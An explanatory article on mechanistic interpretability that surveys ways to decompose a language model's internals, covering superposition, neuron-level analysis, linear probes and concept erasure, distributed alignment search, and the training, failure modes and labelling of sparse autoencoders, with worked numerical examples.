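# Sparse autoencoders, attribution graphs and probes: is there a standard way to decompose a language model's internals?

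## What it means to decompose a language model's internals

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from everything before it. It computes each prediction using a very large set of numbers, called weights, which an automatic training process has tuned. Anyone with a copy of the model can read every weight and every intermediate result, but these numbers have no labels, and no engineer planned the steps of the computation. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out those steps. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this to reverse engineering a complicated computer program from its binary file.

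A програm can be decomposed into variables and functions, but it is not obvious what the parts of a language model are. Some researchers study the model's neurons. Some train a second network to split the model's internal activity into recognisable pieces. Others look for one concept that they have named in advance, or break up the weights instead of the activity. None of these methods is standard at present. Many tools are in use, and nobody has shown that any of them recovers the one correct set of parts. It is also unclear whether one correct set exists.

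### Inside a transformer

Most language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream at the token's position. Each layer in turn computes something from the residual stream and adds the result back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have added. After the last layer, the model turns the stream into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores give the probabilities for the next token. An activation is the vector that the model holds at one layer and one token position.

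The model alternates between two kinds of layers. Attention layers move information between positions. Each contains several heads that work in parallel. A head reads from the residual stream at some tokens and writes to it at another. For example, after "The keys to the cabinet", a head could carry forward the information that "keys" is plural, which the model needs to choose "are" over "is".

MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on one position at a time, and their hidden units are the neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream and passes it through a nonlinear function to produce a single value. The simplest such function, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The neuron affects the rest of the model by adding its value times one fixed vector to the residual stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron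 Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*).

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) decomposes a small model with 67 million weights and four blocks, each an attention layer followed by an MLP layer. Its residual stream has 768 dimensions, each attention layer has six heads, and each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons, for a total of 12,288 neurons. Each MLP layer therefore has four neurons per stream dimension, which is a typical ratio. Elhage and colleagues point out that, at this ratio, the layers below the midpoint of a 50-layer transformer have about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and that all of these neurons communicate through the stream with just as many neurons above.

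One can rotate the axes of the residual stream without changing anything the model does, as long as one rotates every matrix that touches the stream to match. So there is no particular reason for the 200th number in the stream to mean something by itself. The same kind of rotation would generally change the model if applied to the neurons, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. If any of the model's coordinates were going to be meaningful by themselves, the neurons were the natural candidates.

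### Features, polysemantic neurons and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that the model itself represents, such as "this text is in French". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, set out the common working assumption that features correspond to directions in the space of activations. Their example comes from word vectors: take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result is close to the vector for "queen", as if one direction stood for gender and another for royalty. On this view an activation is approximately a sum

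$$h \approx f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + f_3 w_3 + \dots$$

where each $w_i$ is the direction of a feature and each $f_i$ is how strongly that feature is present. The assumption does not fit everything. Days of the week, for instance, appear to form a circle in two dimensions in some models.

Decomposition would be easy if every feature had its own neuron, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. The best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

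The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the subject, gives an example with three features in two dimensions. Features A, B and C are arrows of length one in a plane, 120° apart. Each feature is read by measuring how far the activation points along its arrow (the dot product), then applying a ReLU. With A along the horizontal axis, the readings are as follows.

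| Features present | Activation | Raw readings for A, B, C | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only A is present, the overlap produces false readings of −½ for B and C, which the ReLU removes, so the recovery is exact. When two features are present, the readings identify the right two, but at half strength. When all three are present, the arrows cancel and the activation is the same as for an empty input, so no method of reading the activation could distinguish the two cases.

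Whether this arrangement is worthwhile depends on how often features occur together. Suppose each of the three is present on 1% of tokens, independently of the others. Two or more then occur together on about 3 tokens in 10,000. A model that gave A and B an axis each and dropped C would miss C on 100 tokens in 10,000. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the networks stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. As the features became rarer, the networks began to store extra ones along overlapping directions. Networks without the ReLU never did so.

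The ReLU also matters for reading the features back. Shi and colleagues analyze two features that share a single dimension, one pointing up and the other down. A readout with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly when they are rare, but the best linear readout accounts for only half of the variance of each, however rare they are. A linear method can therefore score badly on a feature that the model stores well.

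Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, however. Suppose two neurons each store one feature, and the two feature directions are then rotated by 45°. Both neurons now respond to both features, but the directions are still at right angles, so the features don't overlap. Shi and colleagues note that nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from superposition and how much from causes like this one. In the 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the classic examples of polysemantic neurons.

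### From neurons to dictionaries and back

Researchers first interpreted deep networks through their neurons. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 2012 onwards that matched neurons to recognisable concepts, but polysemanticity made neurons harder to interpret this way. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations, avoid this problem because they can draw on all the dimensions of an activation at once, but researchers must already know which concept to look for. From 2023, the emphasis moved to sparse autoencoders, which learn a long list of directions, called a dictionary, and rebuild each activation from just a few of them. The aim was to undo superposition without having to name the concepts first. Attribution graphs followed in 2025 and trace how such learned units influence one another and the output. *A Toy Model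 of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) describes them as showing why a model behaves as it does on a specific example, rather than in general. In January 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) reported that MLP neurons give descriptions as sparse as those from autoencoders. By November, groups at the interpretability company Goodfire and in Anthropic's fellows programme were arguing for a return to neurons.

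### Standard in use, and standard in principle

A decomposition could be standard because most people use it, or because it is the correct one. The periodic table is standard in both senses. In interpretability the two questions need separate answers, because researchers may widely use a tool that finds the wrong parts, or ignore a correct one because it takes too much computation or is too awkward to use.

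Researchers use several kinds of tools to study a language model's internals, and none is standard. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) sort most current tools into three groups: those built on learned units, such as sparse autoencoders; those built on directions in the residual stream, such as probes; and separate models that describe activations in ordinary language. They add that few tools work with neurons.

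On correctness, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the definition that most of the argument turns on. A set of units is canonical if it is

- unique, so that there are no rival versions of the list;
- complete, so that it includes every feature needed to explain the network;
- atomic, so that no unit on the list splits into smaller ones.

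Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A list of six units, one per colour and one per shape, could be complete, atomic and unique. Without "triangle", the list would be incomplete. A list of nine units, one for each coloured shape, covers the same inputs but is not atomic, because "blue square" splits into "blue" and "square". If no test could favor the list of six over the list of nine, neither would be unique. After comparing sparse autoencoders of different sizes, Leask and colleagues conclude that the autoencoders do not find canonical units, and they are uncertain whether such units exist.

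### How to test a decomposition

Many of the tests involve changing something inside the model and running it again. Experimenters ablate a unit, or switch it off, by setting its value to zero or to its average over many texts, then look at what happens to the output. A unit's usual value may be far from zero, so setting it to zero can itself be a large disturbance. Scores from zero ablation are therefore not comparable with scores from average ablation.

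Experimenters can also keep the units of interest and ablate the rest. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes a group of six neurons, spread over six layers, that matters when the model is about to write the article "an". The paper measures the effect of ablation with KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of next-token probabilities match and grows as they differ more. Removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. Keeping them and four neurons that are always active, while removing all the other MLP neurons in the same layers, gave 0.053. The six neurons are therefore necessary for the behaviour and, together with the four always-active neurons, close to sufficient.

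In steering, the experimenter adds a multiple of a direction to the activations, rather than removing it as in ablation, and checks whether the output shifts as the direction's label predicts. Experimenters can also steer neurons by changing their values. Arora and colleagues studied questions that give a city and ask for the capital of its state. They found small sets of neurons that handle the step from city to state, and they could change the model's answer by steering those neurons.

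With these operations in hand, there are four kinds of test that researchers apply to a decomposition:

- Reconstruction: does it rebuild the activation? The experimenter compares the rebuilt vector with the original, usually by the share of variance it accounts for.
- Replacement: does the model still work with the substitute? The experimenter puts the rebuilt version in place of the original, lets the rest of the model run, and measures how much the predictions suffer.
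- Intervention: do changes to the parts have the predicted effects? This is the main test of faithfulness, the degree to which a description matches what the model computes.
- Usefulness: does it help with a task that somebody wants done, such as catching harmful text, and does it beat simpler methods?

Not every method can sit every test. A probe for a single concept makes no attempt to rebuild an activation, for example.

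A good result on one of these tests is weaker evidence of good results on the others than one might expect. Reconstruction scores reward a method for matching whatever varies most in the activations, whether or not later layers use it. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which an ordinary sparse autoencoder used 593 of its learned units for the neighbourhood of one high-variance direction. Ablating that direction after the first token of a text barely changed the model's output. An autoencoder whose training also took account of the model's output used two units for it.

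In the same experiment, autoencoders trained only to preserve the model's predictions learned different units from different random starting points. They also changed how the later layers computed the output. These autoencoders passed the replacement test without showing how the original model reaches its answer.

Intervention is stronger evidence, but changing the output by adding a direction does not prove that the direction is one of the model's own units. If features overlap, adding one direction also changes the readings for its neighbours. In the three-arrow picture, adding A lowers the raw readings for B and C by half as much as it raises the reading for A, and any of these changes might have changed the output. This is why Shi and colleagues reserve the top of their six-level scale of claims for an account that correctly predicts the results of experiments it was not fitted to.

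Usefulness depends heavily on the task. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons steer a model about as well as trained methods do, but are usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A classifier can detect harmful text better by using anything that tends to accompany it, even if that plays no part in how the model produces its answer.

All four kinds of test also need a control. In 2009 neuroscientists showed a dead salmon photographs of people in social situations while scanning its brain, and the standard analysis of the time reported regions that responded to emotion. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) collects similar results for neural networks. Probes, sparse autoencoders and even some causal analyses can yield plausible explanations of untrained networks, whose weights are random. A score from a trained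 model therefore means little without a score from the same method on an untrained one.

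## Linear probes and other searches for a named concept

A linear probe predicts from a model's activation whether some concept, chosen in advance, is present in the text. To build a probe for French, for example, one would:

1. collect texts and label each one as French or not French;
2. run the texts through the model and store the activation at one layer, for instance at the last token of each text;
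3. fit a logistic regression, which learns one weight for each dimension of the activation, plus a constant;
4. test the result on texts that played no part in the fitting.

The model's own weights stay fixed throughout. If $h$ is the activation, $w$ the list of learned weights and $b$ the constant, the probe's estimate of the probability that the text is French is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

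Suppose activations had only two dimensions and the fit gave $w = (2, -1)$ and $b = -0.5$. For the activation $(1.5, 0.5)$, the sum $w \cdot h + b$ is $3 - 0.5 - 0.5 = 2$, so $p = 1/(1 + e^{-2})$, or about 0.88. The weights also define the direction in activation space along which the estimate rises fastest. Researchers often treat this direction as the model's representation of French, which is a much bigger claim.

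### Difference of means

The simplest way to find a direction is to take the average activation on the French texts and subtract the average activation on the other texts. This requires no fitting.

This direction is usually different from the one that logistic regression finds. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), which looks for the difference between true and false statements, explains why. Suppose that truth adds (1, 0) to the activation and falsehood subtracts it, while an unrelated feature adds or subtracts (0.6, 0.8). True statements are then at (1.6, 0.8) or (0.4, −0.8), and false ones at (−0.4, 0.8) or (−1.6, −0.8). The two averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the difference of means recovers the direction of truth exactly. Logistic regression instead finds (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to the unrelated feature. This is better for classifying, because every true statement projects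 to 0.8 and every false one to −0.8. But it is worse for steering, because adding (0.8, −0.6) to an activation adds 1.25 units of truth and also removes 0.75 units of the unrelated feature. In the paper's experiments, difference-of-means probes were about as accurate as logistic regression, and their directions had more effect on the model's output.

When the two classes are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the logistic regression weights are $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$, where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the class averages (*The sign of the logistic regression coefficient*, 2014). Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ in effect divides by variance, so the fit puts extra weight on directions in which the activations barely vary.

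### What accuracy leaves open

If a representation keeps all the information in its input, a flexible enough probe can learn almost any task from it. High accuracy may therefore reflect what the probe has learned rather than what the model represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech, using 45 tags. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it for every occurrence of that word. Because these tags are random, a probe can only predict them by memorising which word has which tag. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

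| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The more flexible probe gains 0.1 points on the real task and is far better at memorising, though even the linear probe memorises a good deal. The control also makes layers harder to compare. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0), so it is unclear which layer represents parts of speech better.

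A selective probe can still pick up information that the model never uses. To find out whether the model uses it, one has to intervene.

### Erasing a concept

In 2021 Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing. As *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) recounts, they located a concept with a linear probe, removed it from the activations, and measured how much the model's performance changed. Because a concept can be readable along many directions, they used iterative nullspace projection, which fits a probe, deletes its direction, and repeats on what is left until no probe does better than chance.

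Iterative projection can delete a lot besides the concept. *LEACE* (2023) reran the test for parts of speech in BERT, another early language model. After 20 rounds, the procedure had removed hundreds of dimensions, but a probe could still do better than always guessing the most common tag. The paper offers a formula, also called LEACE, that removes in one step everything a linear classifier could use. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared iterative projection with random deletions. In two of three cases the random deletions did more damage, so the damage from iterative projection was weak evidence about the concept's role. LEACE passed this check, as did mean projection, a simpler method based on the difference of means.

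As a shortcut, many researchers delete only the probe's direction. They conclude that the model needed the concept if performance drops, and that it didn't otherwise. Jiang (2026) shows in *Refit the Probe* that neither conclusion follows. Suppose a model writes the same yes-or-no value $y$ into two coordinates, so that $h = (y, y)$, and the probe reads the first. Deleting that coordinate leaves $(0, y)$. The old probe fails, but a new one can read $y$ from the second coordinate. Whether the model's performance drops depends only on which copy the later layers read. In Jiang's experiments, a refitted probe recovered the original accuracy in essentially every case.

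Jiang trained small transformers and other sequence models on tasks such as tracking whether a string has contained an odd number of ones so far. On that task and one about composing permutations, deleting a single direction reduced performance by at most 4.9%. Deleting the whole subspace found by iterative projection removed 78% to 98% of the accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, while deleting random subspaces of the same size removed at most 3.9%. The models therefore did depend on the information, even though deleting one direction had little effect. In one training run of the tenth combination, a new probe was close to chance after the erasure but the model still solved the task, so it was using something at that layer that a linear probe could not detect.

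A concept also often matters most in a different layer from the one where a probe reads it best. Erasing part-of-speech information from BERT with LEACE had its effect mainly in layer 11, although probes read parts of speech best in earlier layers. Jiang found the reverse in a small pretrained transformer retrained to track how deeply brackets are nested. The probe was at its ceiling by layer 11, but deleting its direction did the most harm at layer 7. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports a sharper mismatch in image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the activations at the objects' positions, but replacing those activations no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, replacing them flipped the answer even though probes recovered little about the count.

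### Do probe directions drive the model?

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show that the answer can depend on how one fits the probe. They gave Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19" and fitted linear regressions to predict the birth year from the activation at the end of the name. They then tested each probe's direction with a swap. If $v$ is the direction, scaled to length one, the new activation is

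$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + (v \cdot h_{\text{source}} - v \cdot h_{\text{base}})\, v$$

This sets the base activation's component along $v$ equal to the source's and leaves everything perpendicular to $v$ unchanged. If the base person was born in the 1920s and the source person in the 1980s, the predicted decade should move towards the 1980s.

With ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a regression, the swap left the mean squared error against the source's decade unchanged at 13.7. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, reduced it to 7.1. A direction trained specifically to make the swap work reached 6.4. The ridge direction was 26° from this trained direction, while the ordinary least squares direction was 85° from it.

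The explanation is again a division by variance. Along each principal component (a set of uncorrelated directions), the fitted weight is

$$w = \frac{\text{cov}}{\text{var} + \lambda/n}$$

where cov is the covariance with the birth year, var is the variance along that direction, $n$ is the number of examples and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. Ordinary least squares has $\lambda = 0$. Take one direction with variance 1 and covariance 0.5, and a nearly silent one with variance 0.0001 and covariance 0.001, which might be sampling noise. Without a penalty their weights are 0.5 and 10, so the silent direction dominates. With $\lambda/n = 0.1$ they are about 0.45 and 0.01.

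Testing the probe on new people would have exposed the problem in Llama, where the unpenalised probe's error rose from 0.05 to 0.38 on held-out prompts. It would not have done so in the second model Emneby and colleagues studied, a small transformer trained on artificial sequences. There the unpenalised probe was about ten times as accurate as the ridge probe on held-out data, yet steering with it had almost no effect. Ridge regression does not guarantee effective steering either. Emneby and colleagues tried about a dozen penalties and kept the one that worked best under intervention, and even then the swap only halved the error. They tested only one large model, and their theory does not cover logistic regression, which most probes use.

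Other work from 2026 gives mixed results. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a probe for true and false statements into the learned units of a sparse autoencoder. Ablating units chosen with the help of their activation statistics flipped the model's behaviour nearly three times as often as ablating the units best aligned with the probe's direction. *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (2026) reports that steering along its probes' directions in the middle layers reliably raised or lowered the probability of the correct token. Some probe directions therefore do affect the model's behaviour, but a probe's accuracy is not enough to identify which ones.

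### Distributed alignment search

Emneby and colleagues' reference direction came from distributed alignment search, a method that trains on the results of interventions instead of on labels. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method. The researcher first writes a small algorithm as a hypothesis about the steps of the computation. The method then looks for a subspace that plays the role of one of the algorithm's variables.

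Their example is a tiny network that computes "p and q". Its inputs are 0 or 1, and it outputs "true" when the sum of its two hidden neurons exceeds 1.8. The neurons' values are the inputs rotated by 20°, so (0, 1) becomes (−0.34, 0.94) and (1, 1) becomes (0.60, 1.28). If the first neuron represented p, copying its value from the second case into the first would turn "false and true" into "true and true", and the network would output "true". The copy actually gives (0.60, 0.94), which sums to only 1.54, so the output is still "false". If the hidden values are rotated back by 20° before the swap, the first coordinate is exactly p, and the swap gives the predicted output. The network therefore does represent p separately, but as a combination of both neurons.

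In a real network nobody knows the rotation, so the method learns it by gradient descent. It runs the model on a base prompt and a source prompt, rotates both activations, copies the chosen coordinates from source to base, reverses the rotation and runs the rest of the model. Training adjusts the rotation to make the output match the algorithm's prediction for that swap, while the model's weights stay fixed. The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps that give the predicted output.

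Geiger and colleagues trained a network to classify whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. They hypothesized that the network first checks each pair for a match and then compares the results. The method found subspaces in the first layer that scored 100%, while a search through groups of neurons reached only 60%. The method can also reject a hypothesis. Scores stayed close to 50%, which is chance, for the rival hypothesis that the network stores the identity of the first object and leaves all the comparing to the end.

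A perfect score can still mislead researchers about what a subspace contains. In a version of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, Geiger and colleagues found a subspace that scored 100% and seemed to hold the relation between two words, such as "dog" implying "mammal". But a second search split it almost perfectly into one part for each word. The model was storing the two words, and later layers could compute the relation from them.

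*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes another way a successful swap can mislead. Suppose one coordinate is −1 for the base prompt and 1 for the source, but no later layer uses it. A second coordinate is 0 for both prompts, but changing it would change the output. Swapping along the diagonal between the two coordinates turns the base activation (−1, 0) into (0, 1). The output changes as predicted, but through a pathway the model was not using.

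### The objection that any hypothesis can fit

A rotation is a fairly restrictive map, and the general definition of an alignment does not require one. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that allowing any invertible map makes it possible, under mild assumptions, to align any network that solves a task with any algorithm for that task. One assumption is that the activations keep all the information about the input. A flexible map can then itself compute what the algorithm would answer after the swap and output an activation that makes the network give that answer.

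They also showed that such maps can be learned. They tested the hypothesis that the model keeps track of the order in which names appear, using sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". They reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy with a neural network as the map on language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only once the model had finished training.

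Restricting the method to linear maps assumes that the model stores its variables linearly, so the method can't then serve as evidence that it does. The restriction also doesn't fully prevent spurious results. In the original paper, Geiger and colleagues had already found that a rotation could raise the score on a random network whose hidden layer was far larger than its input.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem and say that such a network does, in a minimal sense, implement every such algorithm. They deny that this makes every algorithm a good explanation, because an explanation should also predict what the system will do with inputs nobody has tried. If a child judges whether pairs of shapes and faces match by checking each pair and comparing, that account predicts that the child will also succeed with pairs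 of arrows. A contrived map is unlikely to carry over to new inputs in this way, but one that follows the network's own format might.

A result from Sutter and colleagues supports this reply. Their learned map scored low when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. Still, Geiger, Harding and Icard give no general rule for which maps to allow, and expect the answer to vary with the system and the task. A high score on familiar kinds of prompts is therefore weak evidence for a hypothesis, and most of the evidence has to come from tests on new kinds.

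### Finding only what someone has named

Probes need a label and alignment searches need an algorithm, so both can only find what somebody has already thought of. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls the second approach "what-then-where", because the researcher first proposes what the model computes and then looks for where. A search may fail because the idea is wrong or because the researcher looked in the wrong layer, and even a successful search leaves the rest of the activation unexplained. A researcher with accurate probes for a thousand concepts would not know how many more the model represents, or whether one of the thousand is really two features that usually occur together. Listing the model's parts requires a method that starts without labels.

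## How a sparse autoencoder is trained and read

A sparse autoencoder is a small network with one hidden layer, separate from the language model. Researchers train it without labels to reproduce each activation it receives, with only a few of its hidden units active at a time. These units are called latents, and each contributes one direction to the dictionary. The autoencoder usually has many more latents than the activation has dimensions, to leave room for features in superposition.

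### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

As with a probe, the training data are activations from one place in the language model, such as the residual stream after layer 12, and the model's own weights stay fixed. In the basic design, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use as their baseline, the encoder computes a strength for each latent from the activation $h$:

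$$f_i = \text{ReLU}(e_i \cdot h + b_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is the latent's list of encoder weights and $b_i$ is a constant. This resembles a linear probe, except that no labels guide the weights. The decoder then multiplies each strength by that latent's direction $d_i$ and adds up the results, plus a constant vector $c$:

$$\hat{h} = f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + f_3 d_3 + \dots + c$$

Training adjusts all of these numbers to reduce the loss

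$$L = \|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda\,(f_1 + f_2 + f_3 + \dots)$$

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, grows with the total strength of the latents. The researcher chooses $\lambda$, and a larger value gives a sparser but less accurate reconstruction.

Suppose a dictionary has three latents with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (1.2, 1.6). The third latent alone can rebuild it exactly at strength 2, and the first two together can rebuild it exactly at strengths 1.2 and 1.6. The reconstruction term is zero in both cases, but the penalty is $2\lambda$ for the single latent and $2.8\lambda$ for the pair, so training favours the single latent.

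This choice is right if the model has a feature along (0.6, 0.8). But the sums would be the same if the model had only the first two features and they happened to be present together. Because the loss rewards only a compact description of the activations, the autoencoder can lower it by giving a common enough combination its own latent, such as one for "red triangle" in place of "red" and "triangle".

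### Deciding which latents are active

The L1 penalty also makes the strengths too small, an effect called shrinkage. If the third latent in the example has strength $s$, the loss is $(2 - s)^2 + \lambda s$, which is lowest at $s = 2 - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, this minimum is at 1.9, although a strength of 2 would rebuild the activation perfectly.

The ReLU causes a related problem. Suppose the encoder takes the dot product of the activation with each latent's direction. For (1.2, 1.6), the results are 1.2, 1.6 and 2. All three are positive, so all three latents are active and the decoder returns (2.4, 3.2), twice the activation. Training could lower the constants $b_i$ until the first two latents switch off, but that would also lower their strengths on texts where they should be active. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a choice between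 false positives and strengths that are too low. The decoder usually can't compensate with longer directions, because designers fix every direction at length one. Without that rule, training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions.

Newer designs separate choosing which latents are active from estimating how strong they are. The table applies four rules to the activation in the example and to (0, 2), for which only the second latent should be active.

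| Rule | Strengths for (1.2, 1.6) | Strengths for (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.2, 1.6, 2 | 0, 2, 1.6 |
| ReLU after subtracting 1.6 | 0, 0, 0.4 | 0, 0.4, 0 |
| TopK with k = 1 | 0, 0, 2 | 0, 2, 0 |
| JumpReLU with a threshold of 1.8 | 0, 0, 2 | 0, 2, 0 |

TopK, which Gao and colleagues adopted from earlier work, keeps the k largest readings and sets the rest to zero. It needs no penalty, so it avoids that source of shrinkage, and the researcher sets the number of active latents directly. On GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, TopK gave better reconstructions than ReLU at the same sparsity. But every token gets the same number of active latents, however much information its activation holds.

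BatchTopK relaxes this by keeping the $n \times k$ largest readings across a batch of $n$ activations, so k is only an average. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the number of active latents ranged from one on some tokens to more than 80 on others. The start-of-text marker, whose activation holds little information, was among the tokens that had very few. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the comparison across the batch, so a token's active latents don't depend on the other texts in the batch.

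JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent. Readings above the threshold pass unchanged and the others become zero. The penalty counts the active latents (L0) instead of adding up their strengths, so it does not shrink them. A tiny change in a threshold usually doesn't turn any latent on or off, so the gradient with respect to the threshold is usually zero and can't be used for training. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate how the average loss would change with the threshold, using the readings close to it. In the original version, researchers had to find the right L0 by trial and error. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) removes much of this work by penalising the squared distance from a target L0.

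None of these rules has been best in every comparison. On Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, JumpReLU reconstructions were at least as good as those from TopK. BatchTopK beat JumpReLU on GPT-2 Small. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK reconstructed the activations better, but JumpReLU degraded the model's predictions less in most settings. Researchers were still choosing different rules in 2026. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) uses TopK to avoid shrinkage, and *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses BatchTopK.

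### Absorption and hedging

None of these rules changes the incentive to use as few latents as possible, which can cause a latent that looks reliable to miss some of the tokens it seems to cover. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied an autoencoder from Gemma Scope, a set that Google DeepMind trained on Gemma 2. One of its latents is active on tokens that start with S, but not on "short", where a latent for variants of that word is active instead.

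The "short" latent carries the information about the letter instead. Its direction has a small component along the "starts with S" direction that a linear probe finds. This component is about a fifth the size of the main latent's, but the "short" latent activates about five times as strongly on "short" as the main latent usually does, so it adds about as much along the probe's direction. When Chanin and colleagues asked the model for the word's first letter, ablating the "short" latent had a far larger effect than ablating any other. After they removed the component along the probe's direction, ablating the rest of the latent no longer had a significant effect.

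This is called feature absorption, and it follows from the sparsity penalty in the loss. Suppose "short" and "starts with S" are features at right angles, each with strength 1. Two separate latents add a penalty of $2\lambda$. A single latent that points along the sum of the two directions adds only $1.41\lambda$ and reconstructs the activation just as well. In a toy model with four features, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature occurred only together with another. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones. This is a serious problem for using a latent to detect, say, deceptive text, because the cases it misses are hard to predict.

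Matryoshka autoencoders, named after nested Russian dolls, are meant to prevent absorption. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained a dictionary of 65,536 latents to reconstruct each activation five times, using the first 2,048 latents, the first 6,144, the first 14,336, the first 30,720 and the full dictionary. The loss adds up the errors of all five reconstructions. A "starts with S" latent among the first 2,048 then has to fire on "short" even if a later latent is specific to that word, because the smallest reconstruction would otherwise be worse.

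With an average of 40 active latents, the absorption rate in first-letter tests was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK autoencoder. But the reconstruction accounted for 70% of the variance instead of 72%, and training took about 50% longer.

Small dictionaries have a different defect. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that an autoencoder with too few latents mixes correlated features together. Its simplest case has one latent and two features at right angles, a parent and a child that occurs only with the parent. Suppose the parent occurs alone in 30% of activations, both occur in 10%, and neither occurs in the rest. A latent that points exactly along the parent misses the child 10% of the time, for an average squared error of 0.1. Tilting the latent about 17° towards the child adds a small error when the parent occurs alone, but reduces the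 average error to 0.07. The reconstruction term therefore favours a latent that matches neither feature.

To look for hedging in a real model, Chanin and colleagues added one latent to a trained autoencoder and continued training. The new latent responded to links to style sheets in web pages. The existing latent that changed most was one for "rel", the HTML attribute used in such links. It had apparently represented part of the style-sheet feature, and lost that part once the feature had its own latent.

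Widening a dictionary reduces hedging but worsens absorption. Chanin and colleagues tested dictionaries of 128 to 65,536 latents and found some hedging at every size. Matryoshka autoencoders are prone to hedging because their inner dictionaries are small. Giving the inner reconstructions less weight in the loss improved several benchmark scores, but a single weighting cannot always cancel both problems.

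### How a latent gets its label

Training produces directions and strengths but no names. A dictionary may have millions of latents, so researchers usually have a language model write the labels. The standard procedure, which OpenAI researchers first proposed for neurons in 2023, has three steps:

1. run a large body of text through the model and collect the passages on which the latent is most active;
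2. give these passages to a language model and ask for a short description of what they have in common;
3. give the description to a language model, without the latent's strengths, and ask it to predict the latent's activity on other passages.

The label's score is the accuracy of the predictions. In the version McDougall and colleagues use, the model receives a shuffled list of passages and has to identify which ones activate the latent.

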